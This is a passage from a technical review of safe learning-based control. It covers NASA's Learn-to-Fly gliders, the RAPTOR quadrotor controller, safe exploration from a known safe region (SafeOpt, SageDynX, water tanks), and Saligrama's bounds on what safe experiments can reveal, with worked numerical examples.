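Aerospace America reports that in such a test the aircraft levelled off in under two seconds after a human pilot had failed to steady it. Snyder and colleagues say only that the pilot could barely control the most unstable version, using nearly full movements of the stick. In both accounts the software did better than the pilot. As a safeguard, switching off the hidden loop made E1 an ordinary, stable aeroplane again.

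Woodstock had no such protection. The glider hung from a tethered helium balloon and started with almost no airspeed and with air meeting the wing at more than 90°. Nobody has good aerodynamic models for these conditions. On the first flight, the controller immediately commanded the nose up. The tail hit the balloon's support structure and was disabled, and the glider spiralled upside down to the ground.

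On the second flight, the glider got clear and began to recover. The test range was small, so the glider soon had to turn, apparently before the controller had learned enough, and it fell into a stalled spiral. A faulty altimeter then triggered a control mode meant for landing. A stalled glider usually has to lower its nose before it can recover, but this mode raised the nose to reach the desired glide path, which kept the wing stalled.

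A yearly review in Aerospace America reported several successful flights and said they showed the concept was feasible, but did not mention either glider. Snyder and colleagues also call the concept feasible, but add that the Woodstock flights show it cannot yet be applied to every aircraft.

### Who chose the test commands

Engineers made most of the testing decisions in Learn-to-Fly. They designed the test signals before the flight, and the pilot or a program switched them on. The guidance software also commanded slow changes in the angle of attack and sideslip to widen the range of the data. The aircraft selected the terms of its model, estimated their coefficients and set many of its gains, but it did not calculate which test would be most useful next. At Delft, the engineers fixed the order and form of the tests, and the controller could only shorten them.

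The cruise control of Castañeda and colleagues, by contrast, uses its current uncertainty to choose the time and direction of each test. Recursive least squares and NASA's triangular matrix contain the information needed to calculate such an uncertainty. But the thrown drone switches to its new parameters on a fixed schedule, without checking whether they are accurate enough.

A fixed sequence is sensible for a quadrotor with less than half a second to identify itself, because it needs all four motors and has no time to be selective. An aeroplane has many more conditions to explore, and its model will be least reliable in those it has rarely visited. Snyder and colleagues suggest adding an executive function that lets the aircraft learn enough before it has to navigate. Brandon's early plans for wind-tunnel tests included autonomous decisions about where more data were needed. Heim cites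 the lack of such a high-level function as one reason not to call the software artificial intelligence.

*A Learn-to-Fly Approach for Adaptively Tuning Flight Control Systems* (Grauer, 2021) automates a little more of the experiment. In simulation, the same ten-second pilot input is repeated, and an algorithm changes the feedback gains between repetitions. Five repetitions, totaling 65 seconds of data, brought the aircraft's damping and frequency within 2% of the desired values. The algorithm chose which gains to try, but not the pilot's input.

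### A thousand simulated quadrotors

A controller can also do most of its learning before it controls the real machine. *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) required a simulator and a realistic range of masses, sizes, motor delays and thrusts, but no recorded flights of the target quadrotors.

They drew 1,000 quadrotors from this range and trained a separate neural network to fly each one by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. The reward was higher when the quadrotor stayed near a target and its commands were smooth, and a large penalty was subtracted if it left the permitted region. They then trained a single student network to imitate all 1,000 teachers without telling it which quadrotor it was flying.

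Each teacher trained for a million steps, at about 100 steps per simulated second. Their combined training amounts to roughly 116 days of flight, including many failures that would have destroyed real drones. Training the teachers took about 34 hours on a consumer laptop, and training the student took another two.

The student has only 2,084 parameters, which stay fixed in flight. It adapts through a memory of 16 numbers, which it updates at every step from the drone's motion and its own previous commands. Eschmann and colleagues fitted a linear formula to predict the drone's thrust-to-weight ratio from this memory. In new simulated flights, the formula explained 95% of the variation in the ratio, so the network was estimating this property even though nobody had trained it to.

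The network adds no separate test signal. It learned by copying teachers that were each trained on one quadrotor and had no need to find out how that quadrotor behaved. It therefore probably identifies the drone from its response to the commands that already steady it. These commands vary a lot during a recovery, but in a calm hover they would reveal much less.

### RAPTOR on ten real drones

Eschmann and colleagues flew the same network on ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 g to 2.4 kg. The typical tracking error ranged from 7 to 19 cm on a figure of eight that took 10 seconds, and from 17 to 29 cm on a faster one that took 5.5 seconds. They also compared RAPTOR with a network trained only for one small drone, the Crazyflie. RAPTOR was only slightly less accurate on the faster course, with an error of 19 cm compared with 17 cm for the specialised network.

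Other flights tested conditions outside the training range. One drone had a flexible frame, although every simulated frame was rigid. Another flew with a mix of two-bladed and three-bladed propellers. When a researcher struck a hovering drone from below, it tilted by more than 90°, lost height and recovered. Outdoors, a larger drone flew at up to 10 m/s over the ground in a wind of about 7 m/s, and hovered with 1.2 kg of water bottles attached.

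The test most relevant to safe learning began in mid-air. A pilot accelerated a drone to 4.5 m/s and then switched on the network with its memory cleared. The network steadied the drone and brought it back to the point where the network had taken over. Unlike the Delft controller, it did not need a separate period with the feedback turned off, because it had already learned in training how quadrotors generally respond.

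In a second simulator, a quadrotor with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 12 stayed under control but had a substantial height error. The network was trained only on ratios up to 5, and the error largely disappeared when Eschmann and colleagues limited the drone's thrust to that ratio. They did not push the larger real drones to their limits, to avoid crashes, so the flights provide little evidence of how the network fails on heavy drones.

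### What hardware added to the simulations

The flights revealed errors that the designers had not simulated. At Delft, the rear motors turned the drone around its vertical axis about 2.2 times as strongly as bench measurements had predicted. Blaha and colleagues suggest that the wider structure at the front weakens the effect of the front motors. The motors' estimated top speeds were also 17% to 28% higher in flight than on the bench. The bench values also have errors, but a controller designed from them would have started with a noticeably wrong model.

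Some real drones oscillated slowly up and down when RAPTOR controlled them. Eschmann and colleagues reproduced this in simulation by delaying the velocity measurement by 10 to 30 ms, and they concluded that delays in the software and sensors mattered more than errors in the mass or thrust. NASA's first glider failed because of a support structure next to its tail, which no aerodynamic model would have included. Its second glider had a broken altimeter and a small test range, in addition to unknown dynamics.

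Tests on real hardware also show whether the calculations are fast enough. Capone and colleagues' simulated quadrotor needed 100,000 readings a second, whereas the Delft drone flew with 2,000 on an ordinary flight controller. RAPTOR used less than 10% of the computing power available on even the smallest drones.

### What a safety proof would require

The Delft drone's 57 successful launches are compatible with a failure rate of up to roughly 5%. If it had a 5% chance of crashing on each launch, it would survive 57 independent launches about 5% of the time. The record also covers only one drone, launched in one way, in a laboratory with a camera system.

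The theorems in the earlier sections guarantee that a system that starts in the safe set stays there. The Woodstock glider started outside any reasonable safe set, with air meeting its wing from the wrong direction. A proof would first have to show that the glider could reach normal flight before it ran out of altitude, even though nobody had measured the aerodynamics involved.

The thrown quadrotor is a more promising candidate because its fall is easy to calculate. An upright drone falling at speed v can stop within a height of v²/(2(T − 1)g), where T is the thrust-to-weight ratio and g is gravitational acceleration. At 3.5 m/s, this is 0.6 m for T = 2 and 3.1 m for T = 1.2. The safe set would contain the states with at least this much height left, plus an allowance for the time needed to turn upright.

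T is unknown before the tests, so the designers would have to supply a lower limit for it, much as Lederer and colleagues require a lower limit on the effect of a car's brakes. If the drone always reaches full upright thrust within 0.5 s of the hand-over, a 3.5 m throw from ground level is high enough provided T is at least about 1.22. The Crazyflie, at about 1.75, would meet this condition. Proving that the drone always reaches full upright thrust in that time would be harder, because the time depends on how accurately 450 ms of noisy readings determine the effect of each motor.

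## Exploring outward from a region known to be safe

A parked car is safe where it stands, so there is no time limit on learning how it responds to commands, while the thrown drone has less than two seconds. A controller that starts with a known safe region can use it as a base. It makes a short trip, takes measurements, returns, and uses the measurements to plan a longer trip. Castañeda and colleagues' car tests its brakes when its safety filter is about to lose its safe direction, whereas a controller with a base explores deliberately and plans a way back before every trip.

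Suppose a car has to stop within 50 m after a run-up. Its designers know that rolling resistance slows it by 0.15 m/s² and that braking never speeds it up. They also know that the deceleration under full braking changes by at most 0.2 m/s² for each m/s of speed. On the first trip the controller cannot rely on the brakes, so it limits the speed to √(2 × 0.15 × 50) = 3.9 m/s, from which the car would roll to a stop within 50 m. It then brakes fully and measures a deceleration of 4 m/s². At a higher speed v, full braking is therefore guaranteed to slow the car by at least 4 − 0.2(v − 3.9) m/s², and stopping within 50 m requires a deceleration of v²/100. The guaranteed deceleration is sufficient up to 14 m/s, so the controller can safely reach that speed on the next trip.

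| Trip | Highest speed the controller can certify | Measured deceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 m/s | 4 m/s² |
| 2 | 14.0 m/s | 4 m/s² |
| 3 | 17.9 m/s | 4 m/s² |
| 4 | 19.3 m/s | 4 m/s² |

The gains shrink because these brakes cannot stop the car within 50 m if it is going faster than 20 m/s. A fifth trip would add less than 0.5 m/s, so an engineer might well stop exploring after the fourth.

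### Testing only what lies next to something safe

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, made an algorithm of this kind of expansion. It is SafeOpt, which Fiedler and colleagues later ran with badly chosen error bounds. SafeOpt looks for the best setting of some device, such as an electrode array that stimulates a patient's spinal cord, without ever trying a setting whose result falls below a safety threshold. It needs a seed, meaning at least one setting that is already known to be safe. It then accepts a new setting if, for some safe setting at a distance d,

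lowest plausible result − L·d ≥ threshold,

where L limits how fast the result can change from one setting to the next.

In each round, SafeOpt tries the most uncertain setting from two groups of safe settings. The first group contains the settings that could still turn out to be the best. The second contains the expanders, which would certify at least one new setting as safe if their results were as good as the upper error bound allows. SafeOpt can stop once the uncertainty at every setting in both groups is within a tolerance ε. Its best setting is then within ε of the best one that measurements of this accuracy could reach from the seed. SafeOpt does not discover safe settings on the far side of an unsafe stretch.

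*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) uses SafeOpt to tune the parameters of a flight controller. The seed is a set of parameters with which the drone already flies safely, so the method can only improve a controller that already works.

### Trips that end where they began

An engineer can try controller settings in any order, but to measure its response at a distant state, a machine has to travel there through other states and then get back. Reachability analysis helps by computing every state the system could reach, given its commands and the possible errors in its model. In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) count *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, by Akametalu and colleagues (2014), among the early work on control policies that avoid unsafe regions. They consider research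 on learning dynamics and safety together underexplored, and cite as part of it a general safety framework for uncertain robots by Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2018).

*Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (Lew, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) uses reachability to plan complete trips. Its main example is a free-flying robot, such as one on a space station, that carries cargo of unknown mass. The robot starts in a region where an existing controller can hold it, whatever the cargo. It first looks for a route to its goal that avoids all obstacles for every plausible cargo. If there is none, it plans an exploratory trip that is just as safe but ends back in the starting region. It favours trips through states and commands where its response is most uncertain. After the trip, it updates its model and looks for a route to the goal again.

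The robot always has a safe plan, because staying put under the existing controller counts as a trip. The guarantee also covers the whole operation, however long it lasts, because a single bound limits the error in the estimates of the cargo's parameters at all times. If that bound holds, every trip is safe.

Lew and colleagues simulated 250 problems in which a robot carried cargo that brought the total mass to between 25 and 60 kg and moved the centre of mass by up to 7.5 cm in each direction. With a permitted risk of 10%, the robot made 2.3 exploratory trips on average and reached the goal without breaking a limit in 93.2% of runs. A robot that planned with the average parameters and headed for the goal without exploring first reached it without breaking a limit in 19.6% of runs and avoided the obstacles in 39.6%.

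The robot has no data on its own cargo, but Lew and colleagues trained its neural network beforehand on trajectories with many other cargoes, so it starts with an estimate of which kinds of response are plausible. The theorem also guarantees arrival only if a safe route to the goal becomes available at some point. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) points out that the method does not guarantee that the exploratory trips reduce the uncertainty enough for this to happen, and presents a method that does.

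### A return plan for every plausible model

Prajapat and colleagues consider a discrete-time system that cannot be reset between trials. A Gaussian process predicts the next state. A model is plausible if, at every state and command, it lies within β standard deviations of the prediction, both now and after every earlier update. New measurements can therefore only remove models from the plausible set. At state x and command u, plausible models can disagree about the next state by at most the width w(x, u) = 2βσ(x, u), where σ(x, u) is the prediction's standard deviation.

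The controller looks for a plan of H steps that meets two conditions:

- Under every plausible model and every possible disturbance, the machine stays within its limits and ends in the known safe region.
- Under at least one plausible model, the machine passes through a state and command where the width is at least a tolerance ε_d.

The first condition is pessimistic and the second is optimistic. The optimism cannot make the trip unsafe, because the first condition already covers every model. However, the optimistic prediction of where the machine will go could be wrong, so the machine might miss the informative state, and a method that needed to reach that state exactly would fail.

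### What the machine learns by missing its target

Suppose a plan takes a vehicle to an unfamiliar spot in ten steps, and that position errors carry over to later steps without growing. If all plausible models agreed to within 1 cm at each step, the vehicle would end up at most 10 cm from the planned spot. If it ends up 30 cm away, at least one step took it through a state where the models disagreed by more than 1 cm, and the reading from that step is informative. If it arrives within 10 cm, the controller learns from a reading taken almost exactly where it was planned.

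To make this argument exact, Prajapat and colleagues use a second, smaller tolerance ε_c, the width that at least one reading on each trip is certain to have. The two are related by

ε_d = ε_c + L_w·S·(ε_c + η), with S = Σ (L + L_w)^k for k from 0 to H − 1.

Here L limits how fast two nearby trajectories can separate, L_w limits how fast the width changes between states, and η is the largest disturbance. With L = 1, L_w = 0.1 and no disturbance, ε_d is 1.6 times ε_c for a plan of 5 steps and 19 times ε_c for one of 31 steps, the horizon used in the simulations. Longer plans reach more states, but the controller must aim for much more uncertain states to guarantee an informative reading. It also stops exploring earlier, because exploration ends when no safe plan reaches a width of ε_d.

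### A limit on the number of trips

The main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the machine stays within its limits at all times and exploration ends after a finite number of trips. By then the controller has achieved what Prajapat and colleagues call maximum safe exploration. Roughly, it can certify every plan that would keep the real machine at least ε inside its limits, provided the plan can be reached by gradually changing one that is already certified. The margin ε is larger than ε_d and cannot fall below a value proportional to the disturbance.

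The number of trips n is finite for the same reason that Capone and colleagues' controller makes a finite number of tests. Every trip yields at least one reading with a width of ε_c, and such readings use up a limited supply of information. The bound is the largest n for which

n ≤ 8Hβ²γ_n / (ε_c² log(1 + H/s²)),

where γ_n is the most information that n trips could provide and s is the noise. Halving ε_c multiplies the bound by at least four.

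The bound is very conservative. For a machine with one unknown number, a prior standard deviation of 1, noise of 0.1, ten readings per trip, β = 2 and ε_c = 0.2, the formula allows about 9,300 trips. But the ten readings from the first trip already reduce the width to 0.13, which is below ε_c.

Prajapat and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of readings that any method needs in the worst case. For the squared-exponential kernel and n_x state variables, their guarantee and the lower bound both grow as 1/ε² times a power of log(1/ε). That power is 2n_x in the guarantee and n_x/2 in the lower bound. They call their method close to optimal for this kernel, but for a drone with six state variables and ε = 0.01, the two logarithmic factors differ by a factor of more than 900,000, so there may be room for a method that needs far fewer readings.

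### Stopping when more knowledge would not help

Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge that exploring every safe plan regardless of the task would be extremely inefficient. A racing car, for example, does not need to know how it handles in reverse. Their second algorithm, SageDynX, learns only what the task requires.

SageDynX calculates an optimistic value, which is the best reward that any plan could earn under any plausible model, and a pessimistic value, which is a reward that a certified plan is sure to earn, after a deduction for model error. If the optimistic value is 100 and the pessimistic value is 60, the controller may be missing a much better plan, so it keeps exploring, preferably near the optimistic route. If further readings bring the values to 92 and 88 and the user accepts a loss of 5, it stops, because although large parts of the model may still be wrong, correcting them could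 gain at most 4.

The controller also does not have to complete the return trip each time, and it seldom does. Suppose it takes an informative reading after 5 steps of a 31-step plan. The remaining 26 steps still lead back to the known safe region under every model that the new reading leaves plausible, and the controller that holds the machine there can supply the last 5. SageDynX therefore already has a valid 31-step plan and can look for a better one from the machine's current position.

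### A racing car, a drone and a pendulum

Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX in three simulations. A car followed a path around an 80 m elliptical track, a drone traced a heart shape in a vertical plane under a constant wind force, and a pendulum swung close to a wall. They measured regret, the accumulated distance from the path of a controller that knew the true dynamics. For the car and the drone, SageDynX had about a tenth the regret of two alternatives, averaged over ten runs, and the researchers observed no violations. Computing the car's commands took 32 ms on average, within its 60 ms time step.

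One alternative never updated its model, and the other explored for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car before starting the task. The comparison lacks a controller that simply follows the path and learns from whatever readings it gets, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from deliberate exploration and how much from updating the model at all.

The simulations also leave less unknown than the theory does. The car's controller was given 9 suitable terms and the drone's was given 21, so they had to learn only the coefficients. Each model also started with prior readings on a grid: 27 for the pendulum, 64 for the car and 256 for the drone (two values for each of its eight state and command variables). The car's readings lay near its starting state, but the grids for the pendulum and the drone spanned the permitted states and commands. Collecting such readings on a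 real drone would have required flying it to those states.

The program checked each plan against 15 sampled models for the car and the drone and 50 for the pendulum, rather than against the complete plausible set. A finite sample can miss the worst model, so the theory requires tighter limits. Prajapat and colleagues did not tighten the limits and instead adjusted the number of samples until the plans were reliable. The absence of violations is encouraging, but the theorem does not cover these runs.

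The drone's known safe region consists of all states in which its velocity is close to zero, whatever its position, so each plan only has to end with the drone moving slowly. This makes a return plan much easier to find than if the drone had to fly back to base.

### Water tanks with a growing safe region

Industrial processes often suit this approach, because they spend most of their time near an operating point that engineers understand. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, by researchers at the engineering company ABB and at KTH in Stockholm, starts from a linear model that is accurate near such a point. The process follows

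x' = Ax + Bu + g(x),

where A and B are known and a Gaussian process learns g during operation. A controller for the linear part comes with a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the operating point and grows with distance from it. The certified region contains the states where some allowed command makes V fall fast enough under the worst plausible g. (Strictly, only a level set of V that fits inside this region is sure to hold the process.)

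Suppose a valve can change a water level by up to 1 cm/s in either direction, and an unknown leak or inflow may add or remove up to 0.6 cm/s. The controller must reduce the distance from the target level by at least 20% per second. In the worst case, the valve can move the level toward the target at only 0.4 cm/s, which meets this requirement up to 2 cm from the target. If readings show that the leak or inflow is at most 0.2 cm/s, the worst-case speed rises to 0.8 cm/s and the region known to be safe extends to 4 cm. The controller can then visit and learn about levels it previously had to avoid.

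In a two-variable test system, the certified region grew by 27.7% over twelve rounds, while the typical prediction error fell from 1.11 to 0.03. Most of the growth came in one jump between the third and fourth rounds. Before that jump, the model's 95% intervals contained only 37% of the test values, so the early certificates used error bounds that were far too narrow. The system stayed within its limits, but the theorem could not guarantee this in those early rounds.

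The main test was a simulated plant with three connected tanks, each with its own outlet valve. The levels had to stay between 45% and 87%. The controller began with 200 readings from steady operation, then explored for about 2,000 seconds, moving between target levels without violating the limits. When the safety condition was removed, the level in the third tank briefly fell to 44.8% while the target was 45.2%. The failure was mild and the target was already close to the limit, so the comparison provides little evidence about larger disturbances.

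The targets do the exploring here, since the method does not favour uncertain commands, even in a version that adds a reward for uncertainty.

The choice of kernel also mattered in the tank study. With the common squared-exponential kernel, the 95% intervals for the second tank contained only 54% of the test values, compared with 94% and 99.9% for two kernels that allow rougher functions. The exact Gaussian process was also too slow, taking 66 seconds per query on a plant with a time step of one second, while an approximation took about 0.03 seconds. The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee applies to each step without adding up the risk over a run, and that it depends on well-calibrated uncertainty estimates. They have not yet tried the method on a real plant.

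### When the same command can end differently

Wind can carry a drone to different places on two flights with identical commands. Brogat-Motte and colleagues therefore learn the probability that a control keeps the machine safe. A control here is a complete rule for one run, such as a sequence of directions. They start with no model of the dynamics, but they need one control known to be safe with high probability and one known to end where an operator can reset the machine. A single control can do both.

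In each round, the method considers all controls whose lowest plausible probabilities of staying safe and of ending in the reset region are both high enough. It runs the most uncertain of these many times and updates its estimates for similar controls. It stops when the largest uncertainty among the acceptable controls falls below a tolerance. Brogat-Motte and colleagues prove that the method stops after a finite number of rounds and that every control it runs meets both probability requirements. The controls still acceptable at the end form a certified collection for later use.

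Their simulated vehicle had to stay inside a square 20 units wide, with strong random disturbances around one point, and finish within 2.5 units of the centre. After 1,000 rounds, they compared the predicted safety of 1,000 controls with its true value:

| Permitted probability of being unsafe | Mean squared error of the predicted safety |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.70 |
| 30% | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.37 |
| No limit | 0.002 |

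An error of 0.70 is very large for a probability. It probably reflects the many controls that the cautious version never came near, for which the model predicts a probability of safety close to zero. These low predictions keep the machine safe, but after 1,000 rounds the controller had learned little about most of its options.

The guarantee applies to each moment separately, as does Pan and colleagues' 60% margin, whereas Lew and colleagues' guarantee covers the whole trajectory. For very smooth dynamics, the theorem also requires the number of runs per control to grow with the cube of the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, 1,000 rounds would require a billion runs per control, while the simulation used 200 to estimate its probabilities.

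The method requires the system to be reset after every run. Brogat-Motte and colleagues think this is realistic for drones and driving robots, at least during training. A batch chemical reactor is harder to reset, because an operator often can't do so once an irreversible reaction has begun.

### Who has a safe region to start from

A controller that explores outward with a return plan takes its readings while it still has a way out. Capone and colleagues' controller explores only when it cannot certify any command as safe, so it may have to try full throttle 5 m from the limit. Exploring outward can also provide a performance guarantee. SageDynX's final plan is provably nearly as good as any safe plan it could have reached. Safety filters can keep a machine within its limits, but Prajapat and colleagues note that they usually lose the performance guarantees of the algorithm they correct.

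These methods need a region known to be safe, and a machine without data may not have one. Prajapat and colleagues require a controller that keeps the machine in the region under every plausible model, and enough control to steer it from any state there to any other. For SageDynX, the model must also be accurate to within ε_c throughout the region for every allowed command, so someone must already have measured or derived the machine's response there. These conditions are hardest to meet before any readings, when the set of plausible models is largest.

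The loaded car from the first section had a predicted brake effect of 1.2 m/s per kilonewton with an allowance of 1.6, so under some plausible models, braking would speed it up. No return plan can therefore rely on the brakes, and at 24 m/s the car would need 1,920 m to stop on rolling resistance of 0.15 m/s² alone. On an empty test track, the same car can start from a standstill, and its controller can learn how the brakes behave in a few trips. NASA's Woodstock glider was dropped from a balloon, so it had no state of rest to start from or return to.

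SageDynX only partly addresses the other complaint, unnecessary exploration. Its stopping rule reduces exploration when the designers can express the task as a reward. In the worst case, it may still have to learn the dynamics everywhere, and its bound on the number of trips is the same as for complete exploration.

For machines that can stand still, hover or idle, exploring outward before the first real task seems the better choice because planning mistakes do the least harm there, but later tests are still needed. The plausible set in Prajapat and colleagues' method can only shrink, which is right for a machine that stays the same. If the brakes wear or the load changes, earlier readings may have ruled out the model that is now true, and the return plan may fail. The controller would then have to discard its old readings and start again from the known safe region, which it would first have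 to reach with brakes that no longer match its model.

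## When safe experiments cannot reveal enough

A controller that explores outward from a known safe region needs tests that are safe and informative. Some machines allow only limited testing of this kind, because every test uses up part of a margin that never recovers. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) proves that a controller for such a machine can stay safe but may have to give up much of the performance it could achieve if the machine's dynamics were known.

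### A device with a limited heat margin

The simplest example is a device that yields a reward of u for each command u but can withstand only limited heating. Each command lowers the heat margin by θu², where θ describes the device's wear, and the margin must never fall below zero. The controller cannot measure the margin directly, but after each command it gets a reading of θu with added noise of standard deviation σ.

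Suppose the device is either healthy (θ = 0) or worn (θ = 1). The margin starts at d₀ = 4, the noise has σ = 1, the largest permitted command is 1, and the run lasts 1,000 rounds.

A controller that knows the device is healthy issues the full command every round and earns 1,000. On a worn device, the squares of all the commands can add up to at most 4. Full commands would reach this limit in four rounds and earn 4. Using u = √(4/1,000) ≈ 0.063 in every round is better and earns 63.

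A controller that has not identified its device must be safe on both. Suppose its probability of breaking the heat limit must be at most one in a million on either device. It can earn 63 without learning which device it has, but it can earn the other 937 only by finding out that the device is healthy.

### The command that cannot be taken back

Saligrama defines commitment as the first action after which no safe continuation exists under a model that the controller still has to guard against. For the heat-limited device, this is the first command that takes the sum of squared commands above 4. That command is harmless to a healthy device but makes a worn one break its limit. Until then, the controller can protect a worn device by switching to u = 0. In the deterministic systems Saligrama studies, staying uncommitted is therefore the same as keeping recursive feasibility under the worn model.

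The controller must choose the committing command before it receives the resulting reading, so only earlier readings can justify the choice. A run of 1,000 full commands would leave no doubt that a healthy device was healthy, but nearly all of that evidence would arrive after the controller had taken the risk.

### How much the earlier readings can reveal

Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how well data separate two models. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the data's likelihood under the first model to their likelihood under the second, averaged over data that the first model generates. If the divergence is zero, the two models predict the same data and no analysis can separate them. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. If the first model is true, a divergence of two nats means that the data typically favour it by a factor of about e² = 7.4.

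For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means that differ by m, the divergence is m²/(2σ²). After a command u, the readings of the healthy and worn devices have means of 0 and θu, so one reading provides θ²u²/(2σ²). Before commitment, the squared commands add up to at most d₀/θ. The total information is therefore at most

(θ²/(2σ²)) · (d₀/θ) = θd₀/(2σ²).

With the numbers above, this is 2 nats. A longer run does not help, because the formula does not depend on the number of rounds. A smaller command uses less margin, but its reading provides proportionally less information. For example, four full commands provide 0.5 nats each and 1,000 commands of 0.063 provide 0.002 nats each, so both total 2 nats.

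### From missing information to lost reward

Saligrama's general theorem compares a target model, here the healthy device, with an alternative, here the worn one. It uses three quantities:

- α is the highest probability with which a safe controller can commit when the alternative is true. For the device, committing breaks the worn limit, so α is at most one in a million.
- I is the most information that a safe controller can collect before commitment, here 2 nats.
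- G is the reward that a controller gives up under the target model if it never commits, here 937.

In its simplest form, the result is

expected loss ≥ G(½e^(−I) − α) − ζ.

The loss is measured against a safe controller that knows the true model. The correction ζ allows for rare runs that break the target's own limits, and is at most 0.001 here. The bound on the loss is therefore 937 × 0.0677, or about 63. It is a coincidence that the device can also safely earn 63. The bracket stays positive until I reaches log(1/(2α)), which is about 13.1 nats, far more than the 2 nats available.

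The proof treats commitment as the outcome of a statistical test. Saligrama ends the record just after the controller chooses the committing command, before the next reading arrives. The same controller runs on both devices, so given the same past, it chooses each command with the same probability on both. These probabilities cancel when we compare how likely the record is under each model. Only the readings contribute to the comparison, and their divergences add up to at most I.

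Whether the controller commits is determined by this shortened record, so the decision cannot distinguish the models better than the record does. The controller can err by holding back a healthy device or by clearing a worn one. A standard inequality implies that the probabilities of these two errors add up to at least ½e^(−I). Safety requires the probability of the second error to be at most α, so that of the first must be at least ½e^(−I) − α. The controller loses G for each healthy device it holds back.

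This argument does not depend on linear dynamics or normal noise, but the simple formula is very loose because its inequality makes little use of how small α is. Saligrama also gives an exact version of the information argument, which yields a much larger loss. For this device we can calculate the best possible test directly. If the squares of the commands add up to 4, the readings separate the two devices by two standard deviations. To clear a worn device only once in a million times, the test must require a result at least 4.75 standard deviations from the worn average, which a healthy device produces only 0.3% of the time.

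| Calculation | Least chance of holding back a healthy device | Least expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | 6.8% | 63 |
| Exact version of the theorem | 82% | 769 |
| Best test for normal readings | 99.7% | 934 |

The controller therefore loses almost all of the 937. The permitted risk makes a large difference. If the controller were allowed a 1% chance of breaking a worn device's limit, the best test would clear a healthy device 37% of the time. At the original risk, clearing a healthy device half the time would require a starting margin of about 23 instead of 4.

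### What the limit applies to

The theorem limits how well a controller can perform when it must guarantee safety. The controller can still keep both devices safe by spreading its commands evenly or by switching the device off. If we judge controllers only by their worst case, the one that earns 63 on either device is optimal. It falls short only when compared with a controller that knows the device is healthy.

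The loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Saligrama lets the permitted risk shrink as 1/T², so the evidence needed grows as 2 log T, while the evidence available stays at 2 nats. Even by the simple formula, the loss is at least 6.8% of a gap that grows by almost 1 per round.

The loss grows linearly only if the better device has no wear at all. If it has θ = 0.25 instead of zero, its squared commands can add up to 16, and a controller given this value earns 126 in 1,000 rounds, compared with 63 for the worn device. Both amounts grow only as √T, so the loss does too.

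If the alternative is only slightly worn, so that θ is either 0 or 0.075, a controller can safely earn 231 without learning anything, and the gap is 769. But the two devices now behave so similarly that the readings before commitment provide at most 0.15 nats of information. The simple bound on the loss rises from 63 to 331.

A large I does not guarantee success either. When there are several alternatives, one set of commands may rule out the first and another set may rule out the second, but the controller may have too little margin to run both. It may also learn enough but have no safe way to reach the better operating state.

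### A hidden cost in a regulation problem

The limit also applies to linear regulation, a standard control problem in which the controller keeps a state near zero with little control effort. In Saligrama's first version, a constant disturbance pushes the state away from zero, and a command p can counteract it. A second command, q, has no effect on the state. One of the two commands draws on a hidden safety margin, and the controller's only information about which one is a noisy measurement of that command.

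For example, let the state follow x⁺ = 0.5x + 1 − p, with a cost of x² + 0.1(p² + q²) per step. If p does not use up the margin, the controller can set p = 1 in every step, which brings the state to zero at a cost of 0.1 per step. If p does use it up and the margin is 1, the controller can use only 1 unit of p over the whole run. The state then drifts back to 2, at a cost of 4 per step.

With commands between 0 and 1 and noise of 1, the readings before commitment provide at most about 1 nat of information. The theorem then gives a long-run loss of at least ½e⁻¹ × 3.9, or about 0.7 per step. The controller's exact measurements of x do not help, because x behaves the same way whichever command uses the margin.

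Saligrama shows that the controller can lose nearly all of the possible gain over long runs even when p's hidden use of the margin is very small. In one variant, q always uses the margin and p may use a little too. If p uses it at a rate of 1/√T in a run of T steps, the rate is 1% for 10,000 steps. A margin of 1 then allows only 100 units of p, but the controller needs about 10,000. It can learn almost nothing about such a weak effect from its readings.

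In Saligrama's second version, the margin falls with the square of the command, as happens with heating, so commands of either sign use it up. This prevents the controller from collecting readings indefinitely by alternating between p = 1 and p = −1, which it could do if p = −1 restored the margin that p = 1 had used. The loss still grows in proportion to T.

For some systems, designers can calculate the information limit before operation. If the margin falls with the squares of the commands and the readings depend linearly on the commands, the limit is the margin divided by 2σ², times the largest possible ratio of signal energy to margin used. If some combination of commands gives a signal without using any margin, there is no limit. With several safety constraints, a semidefinite program (a type of convex optimisation) gives an upper bound on the limit.

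### Cooling, better sensors and shorter lists

Saligrama's numerical studies show how changing the machine or the task can help where a better learning algorithm cannot. In the first study, the heat-limited device recovers b units of margin per round. With a starting margin of 2, the available information after T rounds is 1 + bT/2 nats. If b = 0.1, it reaches the 13.8 nats needed for a risk of one in a million after about 256 rounds. The controller can then issue full commands for the remaining three quarters of a 1,000-round run. Without cooling, the available information never exceeds 1 nat.

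These figures compare the available evidence with the evidence needed. Saligrama did not simulate the reward. The safety guarantee comes from a separate argument about the likelihood ratio. If the device is worn, the probability that the ratio ever favours "healthy" by a factor of a million is at most one in a million. The controller can therefore check the ratio after every reading.

The second study keeps the same test commands but replaces the original sensor, which measures heating only while a command is active, with one that measures the remaining margin. This sensor would continue to show the effect of a test after it ends. If the squared test commands add up to 1, a worn device has lost 1 unit of margin and a healthy one none. Each later reading then provides 0.5 nats even when the device is idle, so about 28 readings are enough. The controller must know the starting margin, because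 otherwise a low reading could mean that the device started with less.

In the third study, the controller can protect the machine without knowing exactly which of eight components is faulty. The fault will break a safety limit unless the controller counteracts it. The controller can inspect one component per round for 36 rounds, and must then divide its protection among all the components it still suspects. Narrowing the suspects to fewer components allows a higher reward, but ruling out the faulty one causes a failure.

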